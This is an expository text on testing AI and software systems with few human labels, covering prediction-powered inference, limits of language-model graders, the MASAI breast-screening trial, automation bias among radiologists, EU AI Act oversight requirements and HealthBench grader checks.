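| Program | Runs | Inputs and outputs, 10% labelled | Inputs and outputs, 50% labelled | With traces, 10% labelled | With traces, 50% labelled |
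|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NanoXML, version 1 | 207 | 0.43 | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.94 |
| NanoXML, versions 2, 3 and 5 | 207 | 0.44 to 0.62 | 0.72 to 0.79 | 1 | 1 |
| Siena | 494 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 1 | 1 |
| Sed | 363 | 0.19 | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.54 |

The perfect scores are less impressive than they look, because the tests of Siena and three versions of NanoXML produced only two different traces. All passing runs followed one trace and all failing runs followed the other, so a classifier only had to learn which was which. Almaghairbe and Roper did not expect this pattern and assume that it is rare.

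Without the traces, the method failed on Siena even with extra labels. On Sed it was weak even with the traces. Sed's 363 runs contained 341 different combinations of input, output and trace, so nearly every run was unlike the ones the developer had labelled. With 10% of the runs labelled, the classifier raised no false alarms but found only a tenth of the failures. With 30% or more labelled, it found 86% of the failures, but 61% of the runs it flagged had passed. A tester who counted flagged runs would have reported a tenth of the true number of failures with 10% labelled, and more than twice the true number with 30% or more.

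The results were mostly worse when the developer labelled only passing runs, which may be the only kind found so far. In that case, classifiers that used only inputs and outputs misclassified most failing runs as normal.

In a follow-up, *Machine Learning Techniques for Automated Software Fault Detection via Dynamic Execution Data*, Almaghairbe, Roper and Almabruk compared their approach with Daikon, a tool that infers rules a program's variables obey by analysing runs of a correct version. The semi-supervised classifiers did far better than Daikon in most cases, but on one system they performed poorly and Daikon did far better. Daikon needs a fault-free version of the program, which a developer often doesn't have.

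Almaghairbe and Roper knew the correct result of every run, so they could see where the classifier worked. A developer with labels for 10% of the runs would need to hold some of them back to check whether a new program resembles Siena or Sed. The developer can also use the held-back labels to correct the classifier's count, which is more useful.

### Correcting predictions with a few labels

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe how to combine many cheap predictions with a few trusted labels. For an average, the method is a form of the difference estimator, which survey statisticians have used for a long time. Suppose testers want to know how often a model fails. People check *n* of its outputs, chosen at random, and a separate program, the predictor, guesses which outputs are failures among these and among *N* others that nobody has checked.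 For each output, let *Y* be 1 if people find a failure and 0 if they don't, and let *f* be the predictor's guess, also 1 or 0. The estimate is then:

failure rate ≈ (average of *f* on the *N* unchecked outputs) − (average of *f* − *Y* on the *n* checked outputs)

For example, the predictor might flag 12% of the unchecked outputs, which gives the uncorrected estimate of the failure rate. Among 500 checked outputs, it flags 58 (11.6%), while people find 49 failures (9.8%). The predictor therefore overstates the failure rate by about 1.8 points, and subtracting this from 12% gives a corrected estimate of 10.2%.

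The estimate is right on average even if the predictor is poor, because its average error appears in both terms and cancels. The quality of the predictor affects only the uncertainty:

standard error = √( variance of (*f* − *Y*) ÷ *n* + variance of *f* ÷ *N* )

With labels alone, the standard error is √(variance of *Y* ÷ *n*), where *Y* is the human label and *n* is the number of labelled outputs. The predictor helps when its errors vary less than the labels do. Suppose the true failure rate is 10%, people check 500 outputs, and another 50,000 remain unchecked. The predictor agrees with people on 95% of outputs, wrongly flags 2.5% of all outputs, and misses failures in another 2.5%.

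| | Labels only | Labels and predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Variance per checked output | 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Divided by 500 | 0.00018 | 0.0001 |
| Added for the 50,000 predictions | none | 0.0000018 |
| Standard error | 1.34 points | 1.01 points |
| 95% confidence interval | ± 2.6 points | ± 2.0 points |

People would have to check about 880 outputs to get a standard error of 1.01 points from labels alone, so the predictor saves them about 380 checks. Another million predictions would hardly reduce the standard error, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 500 labels.

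Predictions can also increase the standard error. If the model fails only once in 1,000 cases, and a predictor still disagrees with people on 5%, nearly all the disagreements are false alarms. With 3,000 labels, the standard error rises from about 0.06 points to about 0.4, because the correction adds far more noise than the predictions remove. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by multiplying the predictions by a weight chosen according to how good they are. A weight of 0 ignores the predictions, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate stays right on average for any fixed weight, even if the predictions are biased. In the example with a 10% failure rate, the best weight is about 0.7, which lowers the standard error to 0.93 points.

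A tester with few labels could easily break the method's conditions. The checked outputs must come from the same population as the unchecked ones, so people can't check only the easy ones. The labels must also be right, because the correction counts every disagreement as the predictor's mistake. Angelopoulos and colleagues also require a predictor that was not fitted to the test data. A predictor trained on the 500 checked outputs would make too few mistakes on them, and the correction would be too small.

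*Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) describes a method for testers who have no other labels for training a predictor. As in confident learning, they split the labelled data into parts, train the predictor on all but one, measure its errors on the part left out, and repeat this for each part. This uses the labels more efficiently than setting some aside for training, and the results vary less.

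### How many labels an automatic grader can save

Many testers of language models now use another language model as the predictor. Such an automatic grader costs little per answer, and there is hope that it could replace most human labels. Dorner and colleagues show that it usually can't. They consider tests in which each output is simply right or wrong and people check a random sample. The saving then depends on the correlation *ρ* between the grader's verdicts and the human ones. However many outputs the grader scores, *n* human labels are worth at most

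*n* ÷ (1 − *ρ*²)

labels. No other method that is right on average can do better, unless it also uses the content of the individual questions. In the example above, the correlation is 0.72, so the 500 labels are worth at most about 1,045.

They then prove that *ρ*² is at most one half if the grader agrees with people at least half the time but no more often than the tested model is right. In that case, a grader can at best halve the number of human labels that testers need. The example can slightly exceed this limit because the example's predictor agrees with people on 95% of outputs, while the tested model is right on only 90%. If a grader makes half as many mistakes as the tested model, it can reduce the number of labels needed by at most a factor of four.

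This is a problem for anyone testing a very reliable model. The next table assumes a grader that catches every failure but also wrongly flags 5% of all outputs, so it agrees with people 95% of the time. Only the tested model differs between rows.

| Tested model's failure rate | Outputs flagged | Share of flags that are real failures | 500 human labels are worth at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 67% | 1,350 |
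| 5% | 10% | 50% | 950 |
| 1% | 6% | 17% | 590 |

A grader that looks equally good in all three rows saves a lot of work on the worst model and very little on the best. High agreement with people guarantees even less. If a model fails on 5% of outputs and a grader flags 5% at random, the grader agrees with people about 90% of the time and gives the right failure rate, but its verdicts don't help identify which outputs failed.

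Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest factor by which using a model as a grader could reduce the number of labels needed on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a test in which people compare chatbots' answers. The factor stayed below two except when strong graders assessed Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model, and on MMLU it was often far below two. Using the grader's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts helped, but the factor remained below two for models about as good as the grader. In the earlier studies they cite, the effective sample size rarely grew by more than 50%.

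The limit does not apply if checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or if developers have enough data to train a specialised grader. In aircraft collision avoidance, for example, a simulator can show whether a manoeuvre avoids the other aircraft even if it could not have chosen the manoeuvre. Checking is rarely much easier for photographs and scans, because the grader has to recognise the same pedestrian or disease as the model it is checking.

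### Choosing which cases to label

The limit also assumes that people check a random sample, and testers can often do better by choosing which outputs to check. In the first example, with a 10% failure rate and balanced mistakes, the predictor flags 5,000 of the 50,000 unchecked outputs. About 3,750 of these are real failures, and another 1,250 failures are among the 45,000 unflagged outputs. The best way to choose 500 outputs to label depends on what the testers want to know.

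| Choice of 500 outputs | Failures that people find, on average | Standard error of the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random, without predictions | 50 | 1.34 points |
| 50 flagged and 450 unflagged, matching their shares | 50 | 0.93 points |
| 113 flagged and 387 unflagged | 96 | 0.86 points |
| 500 flagged | 375 | no valid estimate |

Developers who want examples of failures to study should check flagged outputs, where they will find seven or eight times as many. But checking only those outputs can't give a valid estimate of the overall failure rate, because a quarter of the failures are in the unflagged group. The third row is the most efficient way to estimate that rate, because it checks a larger share of the group whose outcomes are less predictable. Testers must then weight the results, counting each checked output as about 44 outputs if it was flagged and about 116 if it wasn't. Without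 the weights, they would report a failure rate of about 19% instead of 10%.

The best split depends on failure rates that the testers don't yet know, so they need a small random sample first. They also have to record how they chose each case. Difficult cases are too common among the labelled cases, so without that record nobody can later use them as an ordinary test set.

Choosing cases carefully helps little if the answers are biased. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) studies a program that chooses which pairs of answers an automatic grader should compare to find the best few. Some graders tend to prefer whichever answer comes second. With 120 comparisons by a Llama model, choosing the pairs carefully raised the share of the best answers found from 50% to 51%. Correcting the bias alone raised it to 61%, and doing both raised it to 82%. The experiment used a machine rather than people,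 but if human labellers share a bias, choosing their cases more efficiently will similarly make the result more precise without correcting the bias.

### Estimates for small groups, or without any labels

Reporting results separately for each group and condition leaves few labels for each estimate. If 500 labels cover ten groups equally, each group has 50, and a failure rate of 10% has a standard error of 4.2 percentage points. With the predictor from the example, the standard error is still about 2.9 points. Testers can get more stable estimates by assuming that similar groups have similar failure rates, but this may hide the one group for which the model works badly.

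It is also hard to tell which of several estimates to trust. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) shows that scoring estimates against the same labels used to produce them biases the comparison. This makes the estimate based only on labels look more accurate than it is, and an estimate that uses no labels look less accurate. The paper proposes a corrected score.

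Testers can also calculate the failure rate from how often the automatic grader makes each kind of mistake. If the grader catches a share *s* of failures, has a false positive rate *u* and flags a share *r* of all outputs, the failure rate is (*r* − *u*) ÷ (*s* − *u*). In the example, *s* is 75%, *u* is 2.8% and *r* is 10%, which gives the correct failure rate of 10%. But if the testers believe that *u* is 3.8%, they get 8.7%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds both rates into the estimate and lets them differ between kinds of output. A grader's mistakes also depend on the model it is grading, so rates measured on last year's model may be wrong for this year's.

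*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) uses no human labels at all. It combines several imperfect automatic measurements of each item and uses their disagreements to estimate how often each measurement is wrong. In simulations, its confidence intervals contained the true value as often as they should. The method assumes that the measurements' mistakes are independent after accounting for observed features of the item, such as its difficulty. If two graders are each wrong on 5% of yes-or-no questions and their mistakes are independent, they disagree on 9.5% of the questions. If they make exactly the same mistakes, they never disagree, and both look perfect. Language models trained on similar text may well share mistakes, and testers need human labels to find out whether they do.

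## Breast screening: what labelled cases tell the people who oversee a system

Testers can supplement a few labels with predictions, but in breast screening, nobody knows for most women on the day of the test whether they have cancer. A biopsy can confirm a cancer soon afterwards, but doctors take biopsies only from women they have called back. The label for everyone else depends on whether a cancer appears later. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of software that helps radiologists read mammograms (breast X-rays), researchers waited two years for those labels.

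### The MASAI trial

In European screening programmes, two radiologists usually read each mammogram. They find more cancers than one would, but many countries are short of breast radiologists. MASAI tested whether software could pick out the mammograms that need a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, 105,934 women joined the trial at four sites in south-west Sweden. After each woman's mammogram, a computer assigned her at random to standard double reading or to reading with software, which worked as follows:

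1. Transpara, a commercial system, gives the mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist reads it if the score is 1 to 9, and two read it if the score is 10.
3. For scores of 8 or more, the software also marks suspicious areas. The radiologist looks at the image without the marks first.
4. The radiologists decide whether to recall the woman for further examination. The researchers asked them to recall the 1% of women with the highest scores, except for obvious false alarms.

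The next table combines the screening results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) with the final results from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). An interval cancer is one that screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. The counts of interval cancers are calculated from the published rates.

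| | With software | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists using the software found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. The trial mainly tested whether using the software would lead to more missed cancers, and the researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20% in the rate of interval cancers. The measured rate was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The upper limit is just within the 20% margin, but the result does not show that the software reduced interval cancers.

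The result also depends on the radiologists who took part. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in the trial's earlier safety analysis, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, that 14 of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience. All 16 worked at one centre, with one type of X-ray machine.

### Why the truth arrives late

In the software group, radiologists cleared 51,933 women without biopsies to confirm that the women had no cancer. Immediately after screening, the only known cancers are the ones that screening found, so sensitivity is 100% by definition, and would be even if the radiologists had found only ten cancers. The figure then falls as missed cancers are diagnosed. The middle row of the next table is based on the assumption that half of the interval cancers appear in the first year.

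| When testers calculate sensitivity | With software | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately after screening | 338 ÷ 338 = 100% | 262 ÷ 262 = 100% |
| After one year | 338 ÷ 379 = 89% | 262 ÷ 308.5 = 85% |
| After two years | 338 ÷ 420 = 80.5% | 262 ÷ 355 = 73.8% |

An early figure flatters both groups and also hides part of the difference between them.

Even two years may be too short to find all the cancers. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number, yet the researchers know of 420 in the group screened with the software and 355 in the other. Some of this difference may be due to chance. The rest is probably because radiologists using the software found some cancers early, while similar cancers in the other group remain undiscovered. If the other group also had 420 cancers, the sensitivity of its screening was really 62%.

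Some of the undiscovered cancers might never cause harm. Finding them raises sensitivity but exposes women to unnecessary treatment. Hernström and colleagues looked for this among in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue. Radiologists found more of these with the software, but no more of the lowest grade. None of the trial's analyses directly measured unnecessary diagnoses or deaths from breast cancer.

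In situ cancers also show how uneven the labels are. Radiologists found 68 with the software and 45 without it. Only about seven more appeared between screenings in the group with the software and about four in the group without it, so sensitivity for in situ cancers was just over 90% in both groups. But an in situ cancer seldom causes symptoms within two years, so a missed one is rarely counted.

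Sensitivity figures from different studies are therefore hard to compare without knowing the length of follow-up. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, an evaluation of Google's software on 115,973 British mammograms, followed women for 39 months. The first human reader's sensitivity was 43.7% and the software's was 54.1%. The NHS screens women every three years, so 39 months is long enough to include many cancers found at the next visit. Counting those cancers may explain part of the gap between these figures and MASAI's, although a single reader also finds fewer cancers than two readers do.

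As in the London eye-screening study, labels can also favour the people who made the original decision. If new software flags a slow-growing cancer on an old mammogram that radiologists had cleared, the test may count that as a false positive. MASAI largely avoids this problem because radiologists in each group acted on their own suspicions and the researchers followed both groups for the same length of time.

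A further examination can reveal some of the missing answers sooner. In the trial described in *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, researchers selected women with a clear mammogram but a software score in the top 6.9%, and offered an MRI scan to half of those who agreed to take part. The scans find missed cancers in that group but provide no information about women with low scores.

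Every interval cancer counts against a screening programme, but it would be unfair to blame readers for all of them. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the screening mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. They saw signs of cancer in 37 (31%) and nothing suspicious in the other 82.

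Follow-up is therefore part of the test data. Each record needs the image, the readers' decisions, any biopsy result, later diagnoses and the date follow-up ended. Lång and colleagues plan to store MASAI's mammograms so that researchers can test later versions of the software against the outcomes without waiting another two years. However, a mammogram showing a cancer that only the new version can find may still be labelled "healthy".

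### Choosing who gets a second reader

In breast screening, the software is overseen by radiologists, who decide what to do about each mammogram, and managers, who decide how much work to give the software. Labelled cases help managers choose the score at which a second radiologist reviews a mammogram. The next table shows the cancers found in the software group when the trial had enrolled about 80,000 women.

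| Risk score | Women | Cancers found | Women per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8 or 9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |
| Highest 1% (included in the row above) | 490 | 136 | about 4 |

With the threshold at 10, two radiologists read the mammograms of only 7% of women, but those mammograms contain 85% of the cancers found. Lowering the threshold to 8 would add 6,351 readings. The table cannot show how many more cancers this would find, because it includes only cancers that radiologists detected. Managers need data on the interval cancers to find that out. In earlier studies of the same software on old mammograms, 87% to 90% of the cancers found at screening had a score of 10, but only 45% of the interval cancers did.

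A threshold that works in one place may not work elsewhere. The makers of Transpara calibrated it to give about 10% of women a score of 10, but in MASAI it gave that score to 7.2%. When researchers installed Google's software at 12 British sites, the scores shifted enough that the threshold needed recalibrating.

Managers also need a rule for mammograms that the software cannot read. These made up 0.7% of the software group in MASAI, and radiologists gave them the standard reading. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, a Scottish study, the software did not read 10.4% of the examinations it received, because they met its exclusion criteria. A workload estimate that ignored such cases would be too low.

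Radiologists can use results for separate types of case to see where to be careful. In MASAI, the software group had more false positives among women aged 60 and over. Radiologists also found fewer invasive lobular cancers with the software (31, compared with 40 without it), although they found more of most other types. The difference in lobular cancers could easily be due to chance, but these cancers can be hard to see on a mammogram, so a manager would have good reason to check the result again when more cases are available.

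### Seeded cases that measure the reader

Supervisors put seeded cases, which have known answers, into a reader's ordinary work to measure the reader rather than the software. The NHS does something similar with PERFORMS, a series of test sets that its readers must interpret as part of quality assurance. Each set contains mammograms from 60 women. In *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, software read ten of these sets, so researchers could compare it with people on the same 600 cases.

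One radiologist's ordinary work provides too little information to judge how well she detects cancer. If she reads 5,000 mammograms a year at MASAI's cancer rate, she will see about 40 women with cancer. If she detects 80% of them, the confidence interval for her detection rate extends roughly 12 percentage points either way, and she has to wait two years for the result. With 100 seeded cancers, the interval narrows to 8 points either way and the result is available immediately.

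However, adding 100 seeded cancers to the 5,000 mammograms a reader sees would more than triple the cancer rate, from about 8 to 27 per 1,000. Readers may become more suspicious when cancer is common. The MASAI researchers relied on this effect when they showed radiologists the risk scores, hoping to make them more alert to high-risk mammograms and less likely to recall healthy women with low scores. A supervisor could instead give each of 16 readers ten seeded cancers a year. This would hardly change how often they see cancer, and the 160 cases would be enough to estimate the group's sensitivity to within about 6 percentage points, though ten cases are too few to judge any one reader.

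Seeded cases can also contain wrong advice, such as a low risk score for a cancer. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee radiologists, counts it as automation bias when a trainee gives the same wrong answer as the software.

Without labels, it is hard to interpret how often readers overrule the software. The MASAI researchers had asked for recalls among women with the highest 1% of scores, but by the time of the safety analysis, radiologists had recalled only 189 of these 490 women (39%) and found 136 cancers. Overruling the software this often could show sound judgement or misplaced confidence. Whether radiologists were right to clear the other 301 women depends on follow-up. Sánchez (2026) makes the same point about low rates of disagreement in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of evidence on doctors who use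 AI. Readers may rarely disagree because they accept everything, or because the software is nearly always right.

### How many cleared cases to re-read

Once the software is in routine use, managers can have experts re-read a random sample of the cleared mammograms. A miss is a mammogram on which the experts see signs that should have led to a recall. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one miss if misses make up 1% of cleared cases, managers need a sample of 299 (ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99, rounded up), by the same calculation as for aircraft landings without a failure. If the experts recognise only 80% of misses, managers need 373 cases. Measuring the miss rate is much harder than finding a miss, because a single miss among 299 cases is consistent with any rate from about 0.01% to 1.9%.

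For breast screening, a 1% miss rate is far too high a rate to look for. It would mean about 519 misses among the women cleared in MASAI's software group, more than the number of cancers found. If 31% of the 82 interval cancers were visible on the mammogram, as in the Swiss study, there were actually about 26 misses, or one in 2,000 cleared women. The times in the next table use Lång and colleagues' assumption that a radiologist reads 50 mammograms an hour.

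| Miss rate among cleared cases | Re-readings for a 95% chance of finding at least one miss | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 6 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 60 hours |
| 0.05% (one in 2,000) | 5,990 | 120 hours |

Managers need even more re-readings to notice that misses have doubled from one in 2,000 to one in 1,000. With 20,000 re-readings, they would expect 10 misses at the old rate and 20 at the new one. An alarm set at 16 or more misses would detect the doubling 84% of the time and give a false alarm about 5% of the time. The re-readings would take 400 hours, roughly two fifths of the reading time the software saved in the whole trial.

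Managers can reduce the work by having experts re-read a larger share of the suspicious cases than of the others. At the time of the safety analysis, radiologists had cleared 2,459 women with a score of 10, about 6% of all cleared women in the software group. Experts could re-read all of these cases and a random sample of the rest, then weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. The sample must include low scores, because the software's own mistakes are among them.

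### When radiologists get wrong advice

These checks are necessary because a reader may make an error by following the software. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues measured this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms. The radiologists assigned each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps doctors decide what to do next. They saw a category supposedly suggested by an AI system.

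The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong. The group sizes in the next table come from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the society that published the study.

| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
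|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the advice was correct. A test with only correct advice would have missed the difference between them, and would not have shown that even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the cases with incorrect advice wrong.

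The size of the drop is weak evidence about ordinary screening. The advice was wrong in 30% of the 40 cases, no patient depended on the answers, and only five of the radiologists were very experienced. The experiment also compares right advice with wrong advice rather than with no advice, so part of the gap may exist because right advice made the radiologists more accurate.

In the 2025 experiment *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine doctors looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) in 20 brain scans, with and without software. Of the scans where the software marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced doctors rated 63% as unremarkable without the software but only 23% with it. The share fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced doctors and stayed at 63% among very experienced ones. Each percentage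 is based on only 30 ratings.

### Reliance and loss of skill

Software can mislead readers by failing to mark a cancer as well as by raising a false alarm. Sánchez describes a 2026 study by Taib and colleagues, in which ten NHS readers examined 60 mammograms with and without prompts from software. For cancers the software had missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without prompts and 39% with them. The researchers had chosen an unusually large number of cases with software errors, so the figures do not describe normal work. But they suggest that readers treat the absence of a mark as reassurance.

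Training may not be enough to prevent this. In a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues (2026), 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six written cases with advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted serious errors in the advice on three cases. These doctors reasoned less accurately than the others. All the doctors had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

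People may also lose skill if they rely on software every day. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors in Poland who perform colonoscopies (camera examinations of the bowel). They compared examinations done without software in the three months before and the three months after the doctors' centres introduced it. The share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The patients may have differed between the two periods. Sánchez found no other study that measured such a loss directly.

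MASAI gives little sign of harmful reliance, as false positives hardly rose and radiologists rejected most of the alarms in the highest 1%. But the trial did not test whether using the software made radiologists worse at reading without it. A hospital could check this by having its readers interpret a labelled set unaided before introducing the software and every year afterwards. Sánchez proposes such audits but notes that nobody yet knows how often to run them.

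### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which will apply to most medical devices with AI from August 2028, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The safeguards must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. Providers can build them into the system or specify them for the organisation that uses it. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

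- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions and unexpected results;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output;
- stop the system safely.

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Article 26 also requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

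Article 14 does not specify what share of the system's errors an overseer must catch. A radiologist in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues could have known about automation bias, understood the categories and been free to reject any suggestion, yet still followed the incorrect ones.

### Whether people can do what the rules assume

Ben Green (2022) makes a broader version of this objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly cannot perform the oversight these policies expect. Such policies can do harm, because they make a faulty system look acceptable and let its makers and users shift the blame to the overseer.

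The best reply is that testers can measure the person and the system together on labelled cases instead of assuming these abilities. Separate tests are not enough. Suppose that software misses 20% of cancers and readers recall every woman it correctly flags. If readers find 71% of the cancers it misses, as the NHS readers did without prompts, the two together miss 5.8% of all cancers (20% × 29%). If readers find only 39%, as they did with prompts, the combined miss rate is 12.2%. Anyone who based a safety case on separate tests would therefore report about half the true miss rate.

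Doctors using software can also do worse than the software alone. Sánchez cites a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, those without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why the doctors gained so little. MASAI tested radiologists using Transpara, so its result is much stronger evidence about screening than Transpara's accuracy alone would be.

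Green would probably accept much of this reply, since he wants government agencies to adopt an algorithm only after showing evidence that people can oversee it. If a joint test shows that overseers catch few errors, engineers should give the human check little weight in the safety case. The test has to be repeated because readers may come to trust the software more or lose some skill, and the software will change.

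The reply also works only where somebody can eventually establish the right answer. In breast screening, a biopsy or two years of follow-up can settle most cases. Green was writing about government decisions, such as whether to release a defendant before trial. If a judge keeps the defendant in jail, nobody can find out whether the defendant would have committed a crime if released. People can also disagree about how much risk justifies detention even when they agree on the facts.

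## Open-ended language-model answers: checking the automatic grader against human labels

A doctor can usually tell whether a chatbot has answered a health question well, but nobody can write down a single correct answer beforehand. If a parent asks what to do about a child who has bumped their head, two good answers may share almost no sentences. A third may match one of them almost word for word but leave out the warning signs that call for an ambulance. A program that compares each answer with a stored text will therefore often be wrong. Language models are much better at judging whether two wordings mean the same thing, but they are also the systems being tested.

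People usually write criteria for a good answer or judge a sample of answers, and an automatic grader scores the rest. Testers then compare the grader's verdicts with human verdicts on the same answers. This comparison treats the grader as an ordinary classifier and the human verdicts as its labels. The same requirements on test data apply, although each label is a professional's opinion rather than a biopsy result.

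### How HealthBench scores an answer

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests how well language models answer health questions. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which describes a similar Chinese benchmark, gives its size as 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, the work of 262 physicians. Each conversation ends with a message from the user, and the scoring has four steps:

1. Physicians write criteria for that conversation, typically about 11, and give each one between −10 and 10 points. Negative points are for errors and dangerous advice.
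2. The tested model answers the user's last message.
3. The grader, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, receives the conversation, the answer and a single criterion, and decides whether the answer meets it. It repeats this for every criterion.
4. A program adds up the points for the criteria met and divides by the highest possible total.

For the child with the bumped head, the criteria might look like this:

| Criterion | Points | Met? |
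|---|---|---|
| Lists the warning signs that need emergency care | +10 | Yes |
| Explains how to watch the child over the next day | +7 | Yes |
| Asks how old the child is | +3 | No |
| Tells the parent to keep the child awake | −8 | Yes |

The answer scores (10 + 7 − 8) ÷ 20 = 45%. If the grader misses the bad advice in the last row, the score rises to 85%, so one wrong verdict can make a poor answer look good.

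### How OpenAI checked the grader

OpenAI had physicians judge some of the same answers. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed the resulting 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians. Most combinations of answer and criterion have verdicts from two physicians.

The physicians recorded "met" 77% of the time, so a grader that always outputs "met" would agree with 77% of their verdicts. OpenAI therefore used macro-F1, which averages two F-measures, one for finding the "met" verdicts and one for the "not met" verdicts. The grader that always outputs "met" gets 0.87 on the first and 0 on the second, an average of 0.44. GPT-4.1's macro-F1 was 0.709.

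GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on 3,000 of the examples and found a macro-F1 of 0.707 between the grader and physicians, and 0.681 between physicians.

However, these verdicts cover only 34 general criteria that apply to many conversations, and only the answers that the physicians saw. They give little evidence of how well the grader applies the tens of thousands of criteria that physicians wrote for single conversations, where it might have to recognise a wrong drug dose. Agnoli and colleagues later used GPT-4.1 to grade the summaries that Google shows above its search results, on 41,180 criteria. No physician checked a sample of GPT-4.1's verdicts.

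### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa is another way to correct for agreement that would happen anyway. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected if the two raters' verdicts were unrelated:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose physicians judge 1,000 answers and find 80 harmful. The next table compares three graders on the same answers.

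| | Grader A | Grader B | Calls every answer safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers flagged, of 80 | 10 | 75 | 0 |
| Safe answers flagged, of 920 | 30 | 95 | 0 |
| Observed agreement | 90% | 90% | 92% |
| Expected agreement | 88.6% | 77.7% | 92% |
| Kappa | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0 |

Grader A labels 96% of the answers safe, and the physicians label 92% safe. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would agree on "safe" for 88.3% of answers (0.96 × 0.92) and on "harmful" for 0.3%, a total of 88.6%. Grader A's kappa is therefore (90 − 88.6) ÷ (100 − 88.6), or 0.12. It misses 70 of the 80 harmful answers, yet a report that gave only its 90% agreement with the physicians would make it look as good as Grader B.

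Kappa gives the same weight to misses and false alarms, so a safety test should also report the grader's sensitivity. Measuring sensitivity takes many labels when failures are rare. Physicians would have to read about 1,250 randomly sampled answers to find 100 harmful ones if 8% are harmful, and about 10,000 if 1% are.

Correcting for chance also lowers the agreement among the HealthBench physicians. Pairs of physicians agreed on about 78% of verdicts, but because 77% of verdicts were "met", two raters judging independently at that rate would agree 64.6% of the time. The physicians' kappa is therefore only about 0.38.

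### Whether graders are as good as physicians

A low kappa between physicians also makes it easier for a grader to seem as good as they are. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan and tested nine grader set-ups on the criteria for individual conversations. Two physicians judged each answer separately, and a group that included physicians settled the disagreements. The next table compares some of the graders with the settled verdicts and, in the last row, the two physicians with each other.

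| Grader | Balanced F1 | Average error in a conversation's score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, without reasoning | 0.851 | 14 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.850 | 19 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B, with medium reasoning | 0.825 | 18 points |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.795 | 26 points |
| One physician against another | 0.756 | 24 points |

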